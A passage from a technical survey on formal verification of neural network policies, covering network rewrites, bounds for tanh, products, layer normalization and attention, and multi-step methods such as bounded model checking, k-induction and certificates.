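A rewrite can also make a network harder to verify. If the input z to a ReLU always lies between 0 and 2, the ReLU outputs z. The expression 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) also equals z, but its two ReLUs can each be either active or inactive, so the verifier may have to split on them. ReluSplitter, a tool used for one of the 2025 competition benchmarks, creates equivalent networks with more of these uncertain ReLUs to make hard test cases. An engineer with several equivalent versions of a policy should try verifying more than one.

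### Replacing the network

Kazak and colleagues replaced Custard's tanh units with ReLUs to suit Marabou, and verified the retrained congestion controller, which earned similar rewards.

They wanted to know whether Custard could get stuck at a low sending rate when it had a link to itself. In such a state, the sending rate and delay would be constant, no data would be lost, and the network would choose to leave the rate unchanged, so the next observation and decision would be the same. Marabou proved in about a minute that no such state existed within the input limits. That result holds for the ReLU network, but the original tanh controller remained unverified.

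Competition benchmarks contain similar substitutions. Kaulen and colleagues describe these:

| Benchmark | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys, learned index | A tree of networks, in which the first selects the next | One larger network |
| LSNC-ReLU | A drone's equations of motion | A small ReLU network trained to approximate them |
| Yolo | The main part of an object detector | A much smaller network |
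| ViT | Vision transformers with layer normalization | Smaller ones with batch normalization |

A learned index predicts where a database stores a record. It can be built as a tree of networks, in which the first network selects which other network to run. NN4Sys replaced this tree because verifiers don't readily support switching between networks. An exact alternative would be to run one query for each network that the first can select, restricted to the inputs for which the first selects it. A large tree would need many queries, but the results would apply to the original system.

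LSNC-ReLU shows that the same problem can arise outside the policy. Even if the controller is the one that flies the drone, a stability proof concerns the approximate equations. It carries over to the exact equations only if someone bounds the approximation error and the proof allows for it.

### Why similar reward is not enough

Reward is averaged over the situations an agent meets, but a proof covers every input in a region. Two networks can agree on almost every input even though only one of them satisfies the property.

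For example, let one network compute f(x) = x and another compute g(x) = x + 100·ReLU(x − 0.99), for x between 0 and 1. They agree on 99% of the range, and their average difference is only 0.005. But f never exceeds 1, while g(1) = 2, so a proof of this bound for f does not carry over to g.

The Turtlebot policies that Amir and colleagues checked had the same problem in practice. Their success rates were similar, but only some of them would drive into obstacles.

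### Checking the verified network against the deployed one

Running the deployed network once on a counterexample from the rewritten or retrained network shows whether it fails there too. Showing that an UNSAT result also holds for the deployed network takes more work, and three kinds of check can help.

**Comparing outputs on many inputs can reveal mistakes in a rewrite.** After an exact rewrite, the outputs of the original and rewritten networks should differ only by tiny rounding errors, like those between the *LACE-CRAFT* policy and its exported copy. A difference of 0.01 would suggest a mistake, such as merging the wrong normalization statistics. The test inputs should come from the whole region the proof covers, including its corners, not only from simulated runs.

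Sampling can't prove that two networks agree everywhere. Suppose two versions of Aurora differ only when all nine inputs are in the top tenth of their ranges. Those inputs make up a billionth of the region's volume, so a million random samples would almost certainly miss them.

A verifier can run the original network and its replacement on the same input, subtract their outputs and check whether the difference ever exceeds a limit δ. If it never does, a proof about the replacement also holds for the original, as long as the proof leaves enough margin. For example, if the replacement's action never exceeds 0.45 and the two networks' actions never differ by more than 0.05, the original's action never exceeds 0.5. If the networks instead pick the highest-scoring of several actions, and no action's score differs between them by more than δ, they make the same choice whenever the best score leads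 the second-best by more than 2δ.

This check requires a verifier that accepts both networks, so Marabou could not have compared the two versions of Custard in 2019. It works best when one network is a lightly modified copy of the other. Roy and colleagues mention retraining and quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) as examples of such changes. Networks trained separately will probably differ too much somewhere in the region for the bound to be useful. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which can help a solver share bounds between them.

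After retraining, the most reliable option is to deploy the verified network. The ReLU version of Custard earned similar rewards, so an operator could use it. If the verified file contains extra layers for the property, the engineer should remove them and confirm that the remaining weights match the deployed ones.

Even when the verified and deployed files match, a proof may not hold for the deployed network because of rounding. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with finite precision. Zhong and colleagues' equivalence proof also assumes real numbers, and their software introduces rounding errors of its own. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this assumption explicit by requiring users to declare values as "real". Proving a slightly stricter property than necessary gives some protection against rounding errors.

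### Designing for verification from the start

A developer can avoid most of these problems by choosing a suitable network before training. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, did this for an agent that steers one spacecraft to dock with another. They replaced the existing controller's two hidden layers of 256 tanh units with two layers of 20 ReLUs, removed two of the agent's observations and rewrote the part of the reward that depends on distance.

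They then checked whether the spacecraft would either get closer to its target or slow down within a given number of decisions. With the original controller, verification took a long time, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every number of decisions tested. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target before turning round. The new controller flew almost directly to the target from the same starting point, and Marabou proved the property in all 71 parts of the region studied. Half of these proofs took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes.

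The redesign therefore seems to have improved the agent's behaviour as well as making it easier to verify. It also made the task easier, since training started within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. Because the researchers changed so much at once, it's unclear how much the switch to ReLU contributed. The property also doesn't guarantee that the spacecraft docks. That would require also proving that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it starts approaching, which Mandal and colleagues left for later.

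More recent evidence also suggests that small controllers perform almost as well as larger ones. Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve in 2026, and the smaller one earned nearly the same reward as the larger. That comparison supports reducing a network's size, but it isn't evidence about switching to ReLU, because both versions already used it.

Complicated architectures may lose much more performance. The two reduced vision transformers in the ViT benchmark classify only about 60% and 62% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images on which ordinary classifiers exceed 90%. Some of that gap probably comes from training them to resist small changes to the image, which often lowers accuracy. These transformers are image classifiers, not agents, so the figures only suggest that a large policy might lose performance too.

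There is less reason to change activation functions now than in 2019, because α,β-CROWN and NNV now accept tanh. ReLU still has the advantage that splitting eventually gives an exact answer, so it remains a sensible default for a new, small controller. For an existing tanh policy, it makes more sense to try a current verifier first and retrain only if the verifier can't prove or disprove the properties that matter.

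## Bounding smooth activations, normalization and attention

A verifier that accepts a tanh policy or a transformer still needs sound bounds on every operation in the network, tight enough to decide whether the property holds. Such bounds are only a little harder to find for smooth functions of one variable than for ReLU, but much harder where the network multiplies or divides two varying quantities, as in layer normalization and attention.

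### Enclosing a curve between two lines

Suppose the input z to a tanh lies between 0 and 2. The curve bends downwards over this whole range, so the chord (the straight line through its endpoints) never rises above it, and a tangent never falls below it. With the tangent at z = 1, the two lines give

0.482z ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.420z + 0.342.

At the midpoint, the lines are about 0.28 apart. A verifier can narrow the gap by splitting the range at z = 1 and drawing a new chord and midpoint tangent on each half. The midpoint gaps are then about 0.08 on the left and 0.04 on the right. Bound propagation uses such lines in the same way as it uses the triangle around a ReLU.

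Tanh bends upwards for negative inputs, so the chord may cross the curve if the range includes zero. The verifier can then use a line that starts at one end of the curve and is tangent to it further along, finding the tangent point by binary search. The sigmoid has the same S shape, so it is handled the same way.

ELU is easier to bound because it is convex, so a chord always gives an upper bound and a tangent gives a lower one. SiLU is also convex for inputs between about −2.4 and 2.4. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, SiLU lies between the tangent 0.5x and the chord 0.5x + 0.231. A tool can use these lines only if it recognises SiLU as a single function rather than as the product of x and sigmoid(x).

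Many tangents are valid, and the best one depends on the rest of the network, so α,β-CROWN searches for the touching point that gives the tightest bound on the final output. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to sine, multiplication and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in the language model GPT-2.

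### Splitting no longer gives an exact answer

A small network with curved activations takes one input z between 0 and 2 and computes tanh(z) + tanh(−z), which is always 0. A verifier that relaxes the two units separately gets an upper bound equal to the gap between the tangent and the chord of tanh, which is at most 0.34. Splitting the input range into eight equal intervals brings the bound below 0.01.

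A verifier can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 0.01. It can't prove in this way that the output never exceeds 0, because on every piece, however short, the tangent is above the chord somewhere. ReLU avoids this problem because enough splits leave only straight pieces.

Branch and bound is therefore no longer strictly complete, but with enough time it can still settle any property that holds or fails by some margin, because halving the width of a piece cuts the gap to roughly a quarter. Only borderline cases stay unresolved, and rounding errors make those doubtful anyway. The number of pieces is a more serious problem. A ReLU needs at most two, but a tanh may need more, and the small PPO policy from the library examples has 128 tanh units.

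Each split therefore needs to improve the bound substantially. Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing bounds that it stored during the first pass through the network. It looks up the value at which to split in a table, computed once per network, of the points that leave the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines.

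The choice of neuron matters much more. On a network with sine activations, an older rule for choosing neurons led to 9 proofs out of 100, the new rule led to 56, and the new rule with the table led to 60. For sigmoid and tanh networks, the table never added more than one proof. A calculation for tanh on the range from 0 to 2 suggests why. The best splitting point is near 0.9, and it reduces the area by only about 4% compared with splitting in the middle.

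Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers with four layers of 100 units. Each query asked whether the predicted class stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range:

| Activation | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Tanh | 25 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Sine | 4 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| GELU | 44 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

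These queries were hard because the researchers had removed any that basic bound propagation could prove and any for which they found a counterexample. The gains were smaller on a six-layer tanh network (from 6 to 10). They also depended on the size of the input region. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the GELU result rose only from 34 to 35.

Curved functions are also easy to bound wrongly. Shi and colleagues noticed that an earlier study with Marabou had reported proving 96 of 100 properties for one sigmoid network, although at most 92 could be true because a search for counterexamples had already refuted the other eight.

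### Products of two varying quantities

The standard bounds for a product are named after Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, then (x − a)(y − c) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives the first of four inequalities, and the other three follow in the same way:

- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac
- xy ≥ dx + by − bd
- xy ≤ dx + ay − ad
- xy ≤ cx + by − bc

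For example, let both factors be the same number u, between −1 and 1. The lower bounds become −2u − 1 and 2u − 1. At u = 0 both equal −1, but the true product is u², which is 0 there and never negative. The bounds are this loose because they must also hold when the two factors vary separately, and the product can then be as low as −1 times 1, which is −1.

Splitting once at u = 0 fixes the lower bound. The first inequality gives u² ≥ 0 for u between 0 and 1, and the second gives the same bound for u between −1 and 0. The split also tightens the upper bound from 1 to |u|.

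The largest gap between the product and its McCormick bounds is (b − a)(d − c)/4, a quarter of the product of the two widths. If one factor is constant, the operation is affine and the gap is zero. If both ranges shrink to a tenth of their width, the gap shrinks to a hundredth. Narrow input regions therefore help even more with products than with ReLUs.

A linear program can use all four inequalities at once, but linear bound propagation carries only one lower and one upper bound through the network. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, 2020) found that neither of the two lower bounds is better on average. GenBaB therefore mixes them with an adjustable weight, which it tunes to tighten the final result.

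The electricity grid benchmark, ml4acopf, tests these techniques together. GenBaB proved 22 of 23 queries, and Shi and colleagues found a counterexample to the other. The verifier proved 16 without splitting and 21 when it split only ReLUs, so ReLUs were still the most useful place to split on this benchmark.

### Layer normalization divides by a quantity that varies

Layer normalization, unlike batch normalization, still computes a new mean and standard deviation for each input after training. Normalizing two numbers shows why this is hard to bound. If the first number is larger, the results are always 1 and −1, apart from the tiny effect of the constant ε that prevents division by zero. If the first number exceeds the second by between 1 and 3, its distance from the mean is between 0.5 and 1.5, and so is the standard deviation. A verifier that divides one range by the other computes bounds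 of 0.33 and 3 for the first result, which is always almost exactly 1.

The bounds get much looser if the numbers in the list could be almost equal, because the standard deviation could then be close to zero and only ε limits its reciprocal. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the reciprocal can be as large as 316.

The variance can also cause trouble because it is an average of squares, and an exported network may represent each square as a general product. As in the example with u, the McCormick bounds then allow a negative variance, which has no real square root. A tool can avoid this by treating the square as a function of one variable, with tangents as lower bounds. It can also use the fact that no normalized value in a list of n numbers exceeds √(n − 1) in size. For the 128 values in the SimBa policy, that limit is about 11.3, which is sound but much larger than the values the network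 normally produces.

Shi and colleagues list squares, square roots and division among the operations in their vision transformers. Layer normalization uses these operations, so α,β-CROWN can probably bound a version that the exporter has written out as separate steps. Finding out how tight the bounds would be for a particular policy requires a trial. Tumlin and colleagues list batch normalization, but not layer normalization, among the layers that NNV3 supports.

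### One attention head, step by step

A transformer represents its input as a series of tokens. For an agent, each token might stand for one past observation. An attention head uses affine operations to compute three lists of numbers from each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token with query q, it then does the following:

1. It computes a score for each token j from the query and that token's key: sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key.
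2. It applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights aⱼ that sum to 1.
3. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

In a small example, an attention head processes two tokens, and every query, key and value is a single number. The first token is fixed, with key 0 and value 0. The second depends on an input t between −1 and 1, and has query 1 − t, key 1 + t and value 1 + t. When the head updates the second token, the first token's score is 0 and the second's is (1 − t)(1 + t) = 1 − t².

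| Quantity for the second token | True range | Intervals only | McCormick bounds on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Weight | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Output of the head | 0 to 1.06 | 0 to 1.96 | 0 to 1.76 |

The key falls as the query rises, but intervals don't capture this, so they allow both to be 2 at the same time, which gives a score of 4. The McCormick bounds partly capture it. Their upper limits on the score are 2(1 − t) and 2(1 + t), which average 2, so the score can be at most 2.

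The softmax passes the error on but limits it, because a weight can never exceed 1. The weighted sum then adds more error. Even with the exact range for the weight, multiplying the largest weight, 0.73, by the largest value, 2, would give 1.46 instead of 1.06. No input produces both, because the weight is largest at t = 0 and the value at t = 1.

The next layer starts from these wider ranges. If it multiplied two outputs like this one, the McCormick gap would be about 2.7 times as large as with the true ranges, because each range is about 1.66 times its true width. The wider scores would then produce wider weights, and so on through the network. Depth is therefore a problem even when the bounds on each operation are reasonable.

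### Is the softmax the hard part?

The range of a single softmax weight has an exact formula, because a token's weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, also shows that if each score's range is at most Δ wide, each weight stays within a factor e^Δ of its value when every score is at the midpoint of its range. This factor is about 1.1 for Δ = 0.1 and 7.4 for Δ = 2, and it doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

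Bounding each weight separately still gives a loose bound on the output, because it ignores the fact that the weights sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have the values 3, 1 and 0, and each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each weight can then be as large as 0.576, which gives an upper bound of 3 × 0.576 + 1 × 0.576 ≈ 2.30 on the output. The output can't reach this bound, because the first two weights would add up to more than 1.

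*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proved that the exact maximum always occurs when, for some k, the k tokens with the largest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. For n tokens, a verifier therefore only has to sort the values and check n + 1 candidates. In the example, raising none, one, two or three of the scores gives outputs of 1.33, 1.94, 1.69 and 1.33, so the maximum is 1.94. On small attention models for classifying images, this method proved more properties than existing relaxations of the softmax. It also matched or beat α-CROWN (the version of the tool's bound propagation with adjustable lines) and branch-and-bound methods, with much less computation.

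They also proved that no tighter bound is possible from the score ranges alone. Any improvement has to use the relationships between scores, or between scores and values, such as the one lost in the two-token example.

Ataei argues that the real difficulty is the product of the query and the keys. If both can vary within boxes, finding the largest output of a single head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, as long as the tokens can contain many numbers. The proof uses the score between the tokens to encode max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Approximating the largest output can also be hard. For heads whose score varies over a range between 1.12 and 2 wide, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within 1/200 of the output range, unless P = NP.

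If the query is fixed, the maximum output is easy to compute exactly. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when the sum of e^(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) over all tokens is positive. Each term in this sum depends on only one token, so a computer can maximise the terms separately. It then searches for the λ at which the largest possible sum is zero, which is the maximum output.

This could be useful for agents that remember past observations. If P fixes the latest observation and lets the earlier ones vary, the query for the latest token is fixed in the first layer, so the exact method works for each head in that layer. From the second layer onwards, the query also depends on the earlier observations.

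For heads with a varying query, Ataei tracks the products between weights and tokens as extra variables, so the bound accounts for how weights and tokens vary together. The error of this bound shrinks with the square of the size of the input region. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the region's size, as does the true change in the output, so interval bounds overestimate that change by a similar percentage however small the region is. On all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, the new bound was tighter than linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

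These improvements are large, but they are for single heads. The experiment also varied each head's input after layer normalization, so the bounds didn't have to account for that operation. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a whole network.

### Methods for whole transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* provided linear bounds for the operations in a transformer and propagated them through the whole network. In the same year, the auto_LiRPA library extended linear bound propagation to general graphs of operations, including networks that branch and rejoin. α,β-CROWN is built on this library. DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, is a verifier for transformers that uses zonotopes. The method in the first paper, auto_LiRPA and DeepT all compute bounds without splitting the problem into cases.

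GenBaB added splitting, and this made a very large difference on Shi and colleagues' vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The table shows how many queries each method proved:

| Network | Queries | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
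| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Here too, the researchers had removed the queries that basic bound propagation could prove, which partly explains the low numbers for the methods without splitting. The removal also left each network with its own set of hard queries, so comparing the rows can't show the effect of depth.

Almost all of the improvement came from splitting ReLUs. Across the four networks, α,β-CROWN proved 22 queries without splitting, 235 when it split only ReLUs, and 242 when it could also split the inputs to the products, divisions and exponentials in attention. These results may not carry over to GPT-2-style transformers, which use GELUs instead of ReLUs. Splitting GELUs worked well in the small feedforward networks, but none of the transformers in the experiments had GELUs.

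On simpler networks with a single attention layer, a method with specialised softmax bounds sometimes proved more properties than a general-purpose tool. For the largest of these networks, the method from Wei and colleagues (2023) proved 206 of 500 properties, compared with 176 for α,β-CROWN without splitting and 232 for GenBaB. The search for counterexamples refuted only 18, so about half of the properties remained open.

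Newer work concentrates on the attention operations. Besides the two methods for softmax and single heads, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) proposes tighter bounds on dot products, the sums of products that produce the attention scores. Dot products appear throughout a transformer, so slightly tighter bounds on each one can make the final bound much tighter.

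### The vision transformer benchmark

The annual verification competition has included a vision transformer benchmark since 2023. The α,β-CROWN team designed it to encourage work on transformers, and made the networks shallow and narrow because verification is so difficult (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023).

The benchmark has two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and three attention heads per layer. One has two layers and divides each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and 16 patches. Both use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. Each of the 200 queries tests whether the classification stays the same when all 3,072 input values can change by up to 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds.

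α,β-CROWN solved 84 of the 200 queries in 2024, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Kaulen and colleagues report these results for 2025:

| Tool | Queries solved in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 62.5% |
| PyRAT | 83 | 41.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 33.5% |

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues included the benchmark in the competition's main track. Its 200 transformer queries were among the 544 queries for networks with mixed operations. α,β-CROWN left 79 of the 544 unsolved, so it must have solved at least 121 of the transformer queries. By the same reasoning, Vibecheck solved at least 97.

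All the answers in 2024 and 2025 were proofs. This isn't surprising, because the designers had already searched hard for counterexamples and removed the queries where they found one. As they point out, this makes the benchmark poor at exposing unsound tools.

The benchmark also excludes queries that a basic method could prove easily, so 62.5% understates how often α,β-CROWN would succeed on randomly chosen images. But the benchmark is easier in other ways, because its networks are tiny, their training made them resistant to small changes in the image, and they lack one of the hardest operations in an ordinary transformer.

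Results are more encouraging on another benchmark, whose networks generate a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the image. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. But they have only five inputs, and each query lets these vary over small ranges. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved all 21 queries. A verifier can divide a region with five inputs much more finely than one with 3,072, so a transformer isn't necessarily too hard to verify just because it is large.

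### Transformer policies

The competition results and the GenBaB experiments are about image classifiers, and Ataei's experiments are about single heads of a language model. The only method for transformers in the survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini is not ready for reinforcement learning. Someone may have verified a transformer policy trained by reinforcement learning, since a survey can miss recent work, but there is no well-known example to build on.

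The benchmark transformers are also small compared with the networks that control agents. The feedforward policy that *HALO* describes for the Unitree G1 humanoid has about 209,000 parameters, nearly three times as many as the larger benchmark network. Policies that use transformers are larger still:

| Network | Layers | Approximate parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark vision transformers | 2 and 3 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
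| Policies in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* | Mostly 6 or 8, width 256 | 4.7 to 6.3 million |
| Smallest GPT-2 model | 12, width 768 | 124 million |

The figures for the policies assume standard GPT-2 layers and leave out the parameters that turn inputs into tokens. The policies are research agents, so they don't show what companies deploy, but they suggest that a typical transformer policy is at least 60 times the size of the benchmark networks. It may also attend to many more tokens. LocoFormer, the transformer for walking robots, has a memory that reaches back 896 steps, while the benchmark networks attend to 4 or 16 image patches.

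The width of the input region may be an even bigger obstacle. An input that can change by up to 1/255 in either direction varies over less than 1% of its range. Zangooei and colleagues let the inputs of the congestion controller Aurora vary over the middle 70% of their ranges, which is about 90 times as wide. The McCormick gap depends on the product of two widths, so the gap for a product in the first layer could be about 8,000 times as large.

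Training also affects how easily a network can be verified. Shi and colleagues trained their image classifiers on deliberately altered images, because networks trained without them are usually so sensitive that verification works only for much smaller changes to the input. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include this kind of training, so a standard transformer policy may well be harder to verify than a classifier of the same size.

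A first attempt at verifying a transformer policy would therefore be most likely to succeed with a small network, few varying inputs and a narrow region. Fixing the latest observation would make the first layer easier to bound. Using ReLU and batch normalization would also help, but only if the agent is trained and deployed with them.

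## Verifying recurrent networks, graph networks and sequences of decisions

Most of the properties discussed so far concern a single evaluation of a network. But an agent uses its policy network at every step, a recurrent network applies the same layers to each new observation, and a graph network applies the same layers to each node of a graph. All three cases reuse weights, so unrolling works for each of them. Unrolling makes one copy of the network for each use and joins the copies into a larger feedforward network, which a verifier can treat like any other. The drawback is the size of the combined network, and much of the research on these networks is about making fewer copies.

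### One copy of the policy for each decision

The verification tool whiRL turns a question about several decisions into a single query. In whiRL, a state is one complete input to the policy. The user supplies the range of possible states, a condition I for states where a run can start, a condition B for bad states, and a transition relation T. T(x, x′) is true if state x′ can follow state x after the policy acts and the environment responds.

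For k decisions, whiRL makes k copies of the policy with inputs x₁ to xₖ and searches for values that satisfy

I(x₁), T(x₁, x₂), …, T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ), and B(xᵢ) for at least one i.

A SAT answer gives a complete run that reaches a bad state. An UNSAT answer means no run of up to k decisions reaches one. This method is called bounded model checking.

Eliyahu and colleagues use a toy policy to illustrate how whiRL checks a sequence of decisions. The policy has two inputs between −1 and 1 and one output. If the output is positive, the environment raises both inputs by up to 0.5, and otherwise it lowers them by up to 0.5. To check that the output stays below 10 for three decisions, whiRL builds a network with six inputs and three outputs. The input condition P links each pair of inputs to the previous pair and the previous output. The output condition Q requires at least one of the three outputs to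 reach 10.

Each copy of a policy with n ReLUs multiplies the number of possible ReLU patterns by 2ⁿ, so k copies have up to 2ᵏⁿ patterns. whiRL's developers studied a version of the Aurora congestion controller with 48 ReLUs. One decision has up to 2⁴⁸ patterns, or about 280 trillion, and five decisions have up to 2²⁴⁰, a 73-digit number.

The search is usually much smaller than that, partly because consecutive inputs overlap. Aurora's input consists of three statistics for each of the last ten decisions. The next input drops the oldest three numbers, shifts the rest along and adds three new ones. Five copies of the network therefore have 150 inputs, but only 42 can vary independently.

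Bounded model checking works best for finding faults. If it finds no violation in eight decisions, there could still be one at the ninth.

It also has trouble with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. (Safety properties require that something bad never happens.) For example, Aurora should eventually raise its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. No finite run can violate this, because the increase might still come later. whiRL therefore searches for a run that contains no good state and ends in a state it has already visited, since the system could repeat that loop forever. If the state includes a counter, such as the number of video segments left, no state recurs. For these systems, whiRL can instead search for runs that go a chosen number of decisions without reaching a good state.

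### One check for every step

Suppose a memory value h starts at 0, and each step replaces it with ReLU(0.5h + x), where x is an input between 0 and 1. After one step h is at most 1, after two steps at most 1.5, and after three at most 1.75. Unrolling the calculation into T copies gives the bound 2 − 2^(1−T) on h after T steps. Ten copies are therefore enough to prove that h stays below 1.999 for ten steps, but this proof doesn't cover later steps.

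A different argument covers every step with a single copy. At the start, h is at most 2. If h is at most 2 before a step, then 0.5h + x is at most 1 + 1 = 2, so h is still at most 2 afterwards. So h never exceeds 2, however long the system runs. A statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, like "h ≤ 2", is called an inductive invariant.

Finding an invariant is the difficult part, because a property can be true without being one. Suppose a second value d stores the value h had one step earlier, and the property to prove is d ≤ 2. The property is true, but the single-step check fails because it assumes only that d ≤ 2 at the current step. That allows h = 5, which would make d = 5 at the next step.

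One remedy is to add h ≤ 2 to the statement. Another is k-induction, which means proving that if the property holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. Here k = 2 is enough. If d is at most 2 now and at the next step, then h is at most 2 now, because the next d is the current h. The next h is then also at most 2, and so is the d that follows it. The verifier must also check the first two steps directly, which is easy because d is 0 in both.

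k-induction needs several copies of the network, as bounded model checking does, but the copies can start from any state. An UNSAT answer therefore covers runs of any length, as long as the first k steps are safe too. A SAT answer is harder to use, because the run it describes may start from a state that the system never reaches.

### What whiRL 2.0 proved

whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL, alternates between the two methods. It looks for a violation within k steps, then tries to prove the property by k-induction, and increases k if neither attempt succeeds. Amir and colleagues applied it to the same three agents as before:

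| Agent | Property | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | It eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | It doesn't request the highest resolution after slow downloads | 1 | About 20 minutes |

The Aurora results hold for runs of unlimited length. To prove a liveness property by k-induction, the verifier searches for k consecutive decisions that never reach a good state. In excellent conditions, whiRL 2.0 found no two consecutive decisions without a rate increase, so Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every two decisions. The proofs also don't depend on a detailed model of the internet, because the queries allow each new statistic to take any value that counts as excellent or poor.

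Here, though, "poor" covers only connections where at most half of the data arrives but delays stay short, as happens when the network has little room to queue data. The property does not cover connections with long delays.

The Pensieve proof is even narrower. Each query sets all eight past download times to the same value, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The proof therefore covers only 111 download histories and excludes any in which download times vary, such as one with both a 5-second and a 9-second download.

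whiRL 2.0 can also search for the point at which a property starts to hold. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions. To find out how large the decrease can be, the tool checks whether the output can fall below some threshold, moves the threshold up or down depending on the answer, and repeats. This binary search takes a few seconds. A second search finds how much data Aurora must be losing before it always lowers its rate. Amir and colleagues call the results invariants, but both are limits on a single decision, so neither search needs to unroll anything.

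The second search also found differences between several copies of Aurora that had earned similar rewards after training on the same data. Some failed to slow down only if the worst of their recent loss readings was at least twice the best. For others, whether they slowed down depended on the absolute level of the readings.

For DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs, whiRL 2.0 proved in a few seconds that if all the waiting jobs are identical, the agent always prefers running the second job in the queue to waiting, whatever the level of resource use. This learned preference for one place in the queue explains the earlier violations, in which DeepRM tried to start a job on a cluster with no free resources, and shows that they were not rare exceptions.

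### Certificates

To prove that an agent reaches a goal, a verifier needs some quantity that shows progress. For the docking spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues used both the distance to the target and the speed, because the distance doesn't always fall. Their property requires one or the other to fall by at least a fixed amount within k decisions. The spacecraft must therefore move closer at some point, because otherwise its speed would have to keep falling until it was negative, which is impossible. The necessary k ranged from 1 to 12 across the 71 parts of the region, with a median of 3. The parts near the target were the hardest.

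A certificate makes a stronger argument that needs only one step at a time. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets four conditions:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
- V is never below γ.
- If V is at most β and the agent is not yet at its goal, the next decision lowers V by at least ε.

In any run, V then starts at β or below and only falls until the agent reaches the goal. The run can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because V would have to rise to α. It must also reach the goal within (β − γ)/ε decisions, because otherwise V would fall below γ. The certificate therefore serves as both what control theorists call a barrier function, which shows that a system stays out of unsafe states, and a Lyapunov function, which shows that it progresses towards a goal.

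For example, suppose a policy halves a robot's position p at every step. The robot starts between −1 and 1, positions beyond ±2 are unsafe, and the goal is to get within 0.1 of zero. Let V be the absolute value of p. Then β = 1, α = 2 and γ = 0. Outside the goal region, each step lowers V by at least 0.05, so the robot arrives within 20 steps. It actually needs at most four, but proving the 20-step bound doesn't require simulating any steps.

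For a real agent, V is usually a neural network too. The hardest query contains the policy, one step of the physics, and two copies of V, one for the state before the step and one for the state after. Mandal and colleagues train V together with the controller and check the conditions with Marabou. They add any counterexamples to the training data and repeat until none are left. This produced a docking controller proven to stay safe and reach its target.

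Three other methods failed on the same problem. Two involved computing sets of reachable states, forwards from the start or backwards from the goal. The third divided the states into a grid of cells and recorded which cells the spacecraft could move between. It still found loops when the cells were made smaller, so it could not rule out that the spacecraft would circle forever.

The drawback of joint training is that it produces a new controller with a proof, rather than a proof about an existing controller. An engineer could instead fix the policy and train only V, but a certificate simple enough to learn may not exist. The policy may still be safe even if the search for V fails.

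### Recurrent policies

If a recurrent policy's memory is treated as part of the state, bounded model checking, k-induction and certificates all apply without further changes.

The number of copies of the recurrent layer depends on how they share memory. If the verifier unrolls every decision separately from the first observation, the first decision needs one copy, the second needs two, and so on, so ten decisions need 55 copies. If each copy passes its memory to the next, ten decisions need only ten copies.

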